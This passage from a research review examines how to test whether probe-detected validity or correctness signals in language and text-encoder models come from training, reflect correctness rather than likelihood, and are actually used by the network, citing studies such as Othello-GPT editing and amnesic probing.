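| Study | Untrained network | Text-only baseline | Random labels | Control for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | No | Length | No | Right and wrong answers to the same question |
| Di Cicco | No | Prompt length | No | Prompt length only |
| Chiu and Liu | Not in the main results | Length, format and answer letter | Yes | Another model's vector for the prompt |
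| Kirin | No | Word counts and fine-tuned language models | Ranking probe only | Question features, and answers to the same question |

Random labels mainly test the probe and how researchers select results. Chiu and Liu got 0.53 to 0.58 with shuffled labels, slightly above chance, because they reported the best of more than 100 combinations of layer and position. Shuffling doesn't test whether a probe detects difficulty instead of correctness, because it also breaks the link between difficulty and success.

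A difficulty control can remove a confound that a random-network baseline leaves in. For Ouro's logic questions, finding a proof's length requires working through the rules, which random layers are unlikely to do. Suppose a probe on an untrained Ouro scored 0.58 on the first set of questions, compared with 0.758 for the trained model's probe. It would be fair to attribute the difference of about 0.18 to training. But proof length and prompt length alone scored 0.686, only 0.07 below the trained model's probe, so much of that difference could be an ability to recognise long proofs.

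A random network can reveal cues that the researcher didn't think to list. For example, most of the easy programming tasks might come from one website and share its standard phrases. A probe could still use those phrases to predict success after prompt length was removed from the vector. A random network would probably preserve the phrases too, so a probe trained on it would also predict success, which would reveal the problem. A random network also gives the probe as many numbers to fit as the trained network does, whereas a baseline that uses only prompt length gives it one.

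Prompt length is a poor substitute for either control because it does not account for short questions that are difficult, or for surface cues unrelated to length. A probe on another trained model is a stronger test of difficulty, but it may also remove knowledge that the two models share. Comparing answers to the same question completely removes differences in question difficulty, but leaves any cues in the answers themselves.

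Conditional probing can combine these controls by using the difficulty features and the untrained vectors together as the baseline. Kirin found that earlier versions of the combined probe had compressed 24,576 numbers from the model together with a handful of surface features. In the first experiment, the surface features ended up with 0.011% of the weight, so the probe was effectively a probe on the model alone. Compressing only the model's vectors and adding the other features afterwards fixed the problem.

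## Tests of what the remainder means: altered training and interventions

Suppose a trained text encoder beats its untrained copy by 20 points at detecting jumbled sentences, with enough test sentences and random seeds to rule out chance. The gain may still have little to do with the training objective, because almost any training might have produced it. The probe might also be detecting how common a text is rather than whether it is valid, and the network may never use what the probe finds. Researchers can test these three possibilities by, respectively, changing what the network trains on, choosing different test sentences and editing the internal vectors.

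### Training on meaningless labels

Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, trained BERT networks on five objectives and then ran Conneau's probing tasks on them. For one objective, they masked 15% of the tokens, assigned each masked token one of five classes at random, and trained the network to predict the class. This network saw the same text as the others, but its labels contained no information about language.

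| What the network learned to predict | Swapped words | Replaced word | Swapped clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 50.1 | 50.6 | 50.3 |
| A random class | 68.9 | 50.4 | 63.3 |
| The hidden token's character codes, summed modulo 5 | 82.7 | 54.0 | 68.5 |
| The hidden token's first character | 85.0 | 56.5 | 66.5 |
| The hidden token | 86.5 | 61.7 | 65.5 |
| Which tokens are out of place or random | 91.3 | 59.6 | 69.2 |

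Training on random classes gave about half the gain of predicting the hidden token on swapped words (18.8 of 36.4 points), most of the gain on swapped clauses (13.0 of 15.2) and none of it on replaced words. A remainder on a word-order task is therefore weak evidence that the objective taught the network anything about valid text, while a remainder on replaced words is better evidence. The untrained scores come from Jawahar's earlier study, so differences of a point or two from them mean little.

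It isn't obvious why meaningless labels would help. If a token kept the same class every time its passage came up, the network could reduce its loss by memorising passages, which requires vectors that distinguish one context from another. If the classes changed each time, the network had nothing to learn, but the updates could still have made the weights larger, which may be enough to make the vector depend more on word order. Re-randomising the trained weights would test this second explanation. If the score on swapped words stayed near 69, the size of the weights would be enough to explain the improvement.

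Alajrami and Aletras conclude that linguistically motivated objectives have only a small advantage over the others. This is fair for the first-character and character-code objectives, but neither is meaningless, because a network that can guess the hidden token can also work out its first character or character code. The random-class objective is the only real control, and the gap between it and the linguistically motivated objectives is 18 points on swapped words and 11 on replaced words.

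The training objective behind the 91.3 in the last row gives the network labels showing which tokens are out of place. This is close to supervised training on correctness, so the 91.3 is not a by-product of training either.

A similar control for a text autoencoder would pair each training sentence with a different, randomly chosen sentence as its target. The encoder would receive the same text and the decoder would produce the same kind of output, but copying the input would no longer help. If this encoder's probe scores rose as much as those of an ordinary autoencoder, reconstruction would not be the cause of the rise.

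### Training on shuffled text

Another approach keeps the training objective and changes the text. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (Sinha, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes training RoBERTa, a masked-word model similar to BERT, on books and Wikipedia with the words in each sentence shuffled so that none stayed in its original place. The model was then fine-tuned on normal text for a set of standard language tasks. Its accuracy was on average 3.3 points lower than a model trained on normal text. A model that started from random weights was about 21 points lower, so training on shuffled text closed roughly 84% of the gap.

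Sinha and colleagues attribute most of this benefit to learning which words tend to occur together. But fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so these results don't show what a probe would find in the frozen vectors. They also provide little evidence about correctness, except on CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable English. On a scale where 0 means no correlation with the labels and 100 means perfect agreement, the normal model scored 52, the shuffled one 31 and the randomly initialised one 8. The drop from 52 to 31 is much larger than on the other tasks, but it may be partly due to chance because scores varied so much between runs (standard deviations were 21 for the normal model and 10 for the shuffled one).

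Networks trained on shuffled text did well with trained syntax probes, in some cases almost as well as the normal network, but they were clearly worse on syntax tests that involve no trained probe. The probe had presumably learned from its labels some of the syntax that the network lacked, which makes these results more worrying for anyone who relies on probes.

Shuffled text isn't a perfect control, because some of the original order survives. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) trained a linear probe to predict which of two words came first in a normal sentence, using only the words' vectors. With 10,000 training examples, the probe was 80.4% accurate on the model trained on normal text, 71.8% on the one trained on shuffled text and 50.2% on one trained without position vectors.

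One reason is that Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of a long word stayed together and in order. This taught the network that neighbouring positions are related. Short sentences also keep some of their original word pairs by chance. Even when Ravishankar and colleagues shuffled the pieces themselves, traces of order remained, because some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones. All three of their models were trained. An untrained network with position vectors might also beat 50%, in which case part of the 71.8% would not come from training.

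A researcher could train one copy of an autoencoder on normal sentences and another on sentences with shuffled tokens. Both copies would have to preserve word order to reconstruct their input, but only the first would be trained mostly on valid orders. The difference between their probe scores would estimate the effect of training on valid orders. Subtracting an untrained baseline can't separate this effect from a general improvement in how well the network records order.

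### When training lowers the probe's score

A remainder of zero doesn't prove that training added nothing, because the signal may have risen and then fallen during training. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, studied image classifiers that memorised wrong labels. They replaced a share of the training labels with random ones and usually trained until the networks fit almost all of these labels. They built their probes from the same corrupted labels but tested them on correctly labelled images.

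A probe can still do well under these conditions. With ten classes and 80% corruption, an image has its true label 28% of the time (20% are left unchanged and 8% are randomly reassigned the true label) and each wrong label 8% of the time. The true class is therefore still the most common label for images of a given kind, and a probe that summarises many images can find it.

Ketha and Ramaswamy used a linear probe, which represents each class by a single direction, and a quadratic probe, which represents it by several. At low levels of label corruption, the probes did better on trained networks than on untrained ones for all seven combinations of network and dataset. At 60% and 80% corruption, they did better on the untrained networks in four of the 14 comparisons with the quadratic probe and one of the 14 with the linear probe. When many of the labels were wrong, the quadratic probe did better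 on the early layers of an untrained ResNet-18 than the network itself did at its best point in training.

The probes' accuracy mostly peaked early in training and then declined, though it usually fell less than the network's own accuracy did. A researcher who probed only the finished network could therefore miss a signal that training had created and then partly erased. Probing copies of the network saved during training would reveal this rise and fall.

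Reconstruction training has no direct equivalent of memorising wrong labels, so the study shows only that such a decline is possible. Zhang and Bowman's text autoencoder is a closer example. It scored well below an untrained network when probed for parts of speech.

### Likelihood instead of correctness

Valid text is usually more common than invalid text, so a probe for validity might be measuring likelihood instead. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples where the two differ. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but people often make this mistake. Hardly anyone would write the paper's grammatical example, which is about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole.

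To test whether language models represent grammar separately from likelihood, they took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged copies of them. They inserted one to five random words, deleted one to five words or shuffled a run of five. They trained a linear probe on the last token's vector to tell the originals from the damaged copies, then tested it on other datasets with realistic errors. They compared the probe with the average log-probability that the same model gave to the words of a sentence:

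$$\ell(s)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where *T* is the number of tokens. The table gives 95% intervals of the AUROC for Gemma-2-9B, the largest of their six models.

| Test | Log-probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (pairs such as "The cats licked themselves/itself") | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| CoLA (sentences labelled for acceptability) | 0.62–0.65 | 0.79–0.81 |
| SyntaxGym (groups of sentences that test one construction) | 0.49–0.54 | 0.67–0.71 |

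The probe was trained only on jumbled text, but it also detected subtle errors. In BLiMP pairs that test subject-verb agreement, it scored the correct sentence higher 88% to 97% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 79% to 88% for log-probability. Such a probe therefore seems able to detect more of grammar than unlikely combinations of neighbouring words. SONAR's 93% may also partly reflect this sensitivity to grammar, but only a test on realistic errors would show whether it does.

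The probe did substantially worse than log-probability at distinguishing grammatical sentences that differ in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", which is more evidence against a pure likelihood signal. Across the six models and three grammar tests, its scores correlated only weakly to moderately with log-probability (0.09 to 0.47). Adding log-probability to the probe's input gave no consistent improvement.

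That last result could mean that log-probability is irrelevant once the probe has the vectors, or that the vectors already contain it. Wang and colleagues found that a linear model could explain 51% to 68% of the variation in log-probability from the last token's vector, so the probe had access to much of it.

Average log-probability is also a weak test of the rival explanation, that the probe measures likelihood. If a wrong verb makes one word in a 20-word sentence 100 times less likely, the average falls by only ln(100)/20 ≈ 0.23. The average varies much more than that across ordinary sentences in the study's data, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 to 1.7. A probe that detected the single most surprising word could easily beat the average while still measuring likelihood. A stronger comparison would include the lowest word probability in the sentence, and the sentence's log-probability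 minus the value predicted from word frequencies alone.

With Gemma-2-9B, the English-trained probe also had a higher AUROC than log-probability in all six other languages, scoring 0.83 in Swedish and 0.75 or less in the other five. This is better evidence of a shared grammar signal than the transfer Nellessen reported in SONAR, because next-word training, unlike SONAR's, doesn't explicitly pull translations together. But the study didn't compare the trained network with an untrained one, so it doesn't show how much of the probe's score depends on training.

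A more direct test would train the probe on ordinary valid and invalid text, then use a test set where the usual relationship is reversed:

| Material | Common but invalid | Rare but valid |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | The key to the cabinets are on the table | The key to the cabinets was thoroughly rusted |
| Addition | 2 + 2 = 5 | 7,318 + 4,906 = 12,224 |
| Python 3 | print "hello" | print("olleh"[::-1]) |
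| Chess | Castling after the king has moved | Promoting a pawn to a bishop |

A probe that measures likelihood would rank common but invalid examples above unusual but valid ones and score below 50%, while one that measures correctness would score above 50%. The two groups should have similar lengths, and a language model trained on similar text should assign higher probability to the invalid examples. A score near 50% would be hard to interpret, because a network might represent correctness well for ordinary text but not for unusual text. The test is therefore better at confirming a correctness signal than at ruling one out.

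### Testing the decoder-efficiency hypothesis

Nellessen hypothesises that valid text is easier to reconstruct and that the encoder uses this. The claim about reconstruction is easy to test. Let *E* be the decoder's reconstruction loss on a text, divided by the number of tokens. If the hypothesis is right, *E* should be lower for a valid text than for an invalid one of the same length with the same words. For example, the decoder should reconstruct "23 + 45 = 68" with a lower *E* than "23 + 45 = 86".

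A lower error wouldn't show that the encoder was responsible. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) scrambled the input to language systems and used a trained language model to predict the original order. Scrambling hurt performance on nearly all tasks, but little or none of the loss remained after the model restored a likely order. A decoder that has learned English could likewise put the words of a normal sentence in order with little help from the vector. Results from Adi's autoencoder are consistent with this. Its reconstructions were much worse on jumbled sentences, although probes recovered almost the same information from its vectors.

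A frozen, untrained encoder would help separate the encoder's contribution from the decoder's. The researcher would train only a new decoder on top of it, then compare errors on valid and invalid text. This encoder can't have adapted to valid text, so any gap in error would come from the decoder. If the gap was as large as in a fully trained autoencoder, the researcher wouldn't need to assume that the encoder had learned shortcuts for valid text.

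It is also unclear how much a decoder would gain from knowing that a text is valid. If a share *q* of the training texts is invalid, this knowledge can save at most

$$H(q)=-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits per text on average. That is 1 bit when half the texts are invalid, about 0.08 bits when 1% are, and nothing when all of them are valid. The earlier words often reveal the answer anyway, so the real saving would be smaller still. An autoencoder trained only on clean text therefore has no reason to mark validity explicitly, though a signal could still arise as a side effect of how it stores valid text.

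A researcher could train the same autoencoder separately on text that is 0%, 1% and 50% jumbled, then test each version with the same probe. If the encoder marks validity because this helps the decoder, the signal should be strongest in the 50% version. If the signal comes from shortcuts for common patterns, it should be strongest in the 0% version. In either case, a smaller vector should strengthen the signal, because the encoder would have to compress the text more.

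Another test is whether the vector still predicts validity after controlling for reconstruction error, *E*. Conditional probing would compare a probe given both *E* and the vector with a probe given *E* alone. Any gain would mean that the vector contains information about validity beyond how hard the text is to reconstruct.

A gain of zero is ambiguous. Under the hypothesis, validity lowers reconstruction error and the signal reflects that reduction, so controlling for *E* removes the effect being tested. But a signal that only tracked likelihood would disappear in the same way. The control can therefore show that the hypothesis is incomplete, but can't confirm it. Changing the mix of training text is a stronger test because it changes the supposed cause.

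### Whether the network uses the signal

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* tested whether probes are more accurate for properties that a network needs for its task. It compared networks trained on tasks that required a property, such as the tense of a verb or the number of its subject, with networks trained on versions of those tasks that didn't. The probes did about as well on both. A probe could likewise read a validity signal from an autoencoder even if the signal made no difference to the reconstruction.

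*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests whether a network uses a property by erasing that property from the network's vectors and measuring how much its predictions change. For example, it removes part-of-speech information from BERT's vectors before passing them to the layer that predicts words. It finds that a high probe score doesn't mean that the network uses the property to predict words.

The simplest way to erase what a linear probe reads is to remove its direction *w* from the vector:

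$$h'=h-\frac{w\cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

In the earlier example, *h* = (2, −1) and *w* = (1.5, 0.5), so *w·h* and ‖*w*‖² are both 2.5, and *h*′ = (2, −1) − (1.5, 0.5) = (0.5, −1.5). The score *w·h*′ is zero, as it would be for any other vector after the same removal. A new probe may still find validity in another direction, so the researcher has to keep training probes and removing directions until no linear probe beats chance. Even then, a non-linear probe or the network itself might recover validity.

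Removing a direction can also damage other information. If text length lies along a direction at 60 degrees to *w*, removing *w* takes away a quarter of that direction's squared length. SONAR's decoder might then stop at the wrong word, which would look like evidence that the decoder uses validity. The altered vector may also be unlike anything the decoder saw in training. A useful control is to remove the same number of random directions, which should account for a similar share of the variation between vectors. Otherwise, the comparison will favour the probe's direction.

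A more specific test is to move the vector of a jumbled sentence towards the valid side. If the decoder uses validity, it should return the same words in a more grammatical order. If it returns different words or nonsense, the edit has probably just damaged the vector.

The difference between the average valid and invalid vectors is often a better direction for this edit than the probe's *w*. For example, validity might change only the first of two numbers, while the same random noise is added to both. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the noise, so its direction is (1, −1), but validity changes the vector along (1, 0).

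### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

The best-known intervention of this kind used Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues had found that a non-linear probe could read the board from the network's vectors, so they changed the vectors until the probe reported a different board. Each edit changed one square, for instance from white to black, by taking repeated small steps

$$x'\leftarrow x-\alpha\,\frac{\partial L(p_\theta(x),B')}{\partial x}$$

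where *p*_θ is the probe, *B*′ is the new board, *L* is the probe's error on that board and α is the step size. This is how one would normally train the probe, except that the probe stays fixed and the vector changes.

They then checked whether the network's predicted moves matched the legal moves on the new board, counting both the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included:

| Edited board | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
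|---|---|---|
| Reachable in a legal game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Impossible to reach in a legal game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Each row is an average over 1,000 cases. The second row is particularly convincing, because the network can't have memorised the right moves for boards that never occur in legal games. Li and colleagues also measured how much each square affected the predicted move. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered most were almost always those that made the move legal.

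The edits worked best when Li and colleagues repeated them across five layers. In their example, when they edited one layer, the next layer restored the original disc, presumably using information from earlier moves. A researcher who made only a single edit could easily have concluded that the network didn't use the board. A failed intervention is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't use a property.

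SONAR should be easier to test in this respect because its decoder gets all its information about the input from one vector, with no second copy that could be used to undo an edit. However, the decoder also uses the words it has already produced, and the patterns of English it learned in training could hide the effect of a small edit.

The Othello-GPT result also concerns the board state, which the network needs for its task, rather than correctness. The success of an edit in Othello-GPT is therefore no reason to expect one to work in SONAR.

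### What each result would support

These tests support different claims, and a positive result on one doesn't carry over to the others.

| Claim | Result that would support it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The signal is learned | The trained encoder clearly beats untrained encoders, including re-randomised ones | Which part of training produced the signal |
| The signal is learned through reconstruction | An autoencoder trained from random weights beats the same network trained on mismatched sentences | Whether easier reconstruction of valid text is the reason |
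| The signal is about correctness | The probe prefers rare valid text to common invalid text of similar length | Whether the network learned this or the probe did |
| The network uses the signal | Editing the vector changes the output as predicted, and equally large random edits don't | Whether the edited direction represents only correctness |

An encoder could pass the last test without passing the second. For instance, SONAR's decoder might use a validity signal to produce better translations even if the encoder had learned that signal entirely from translation.
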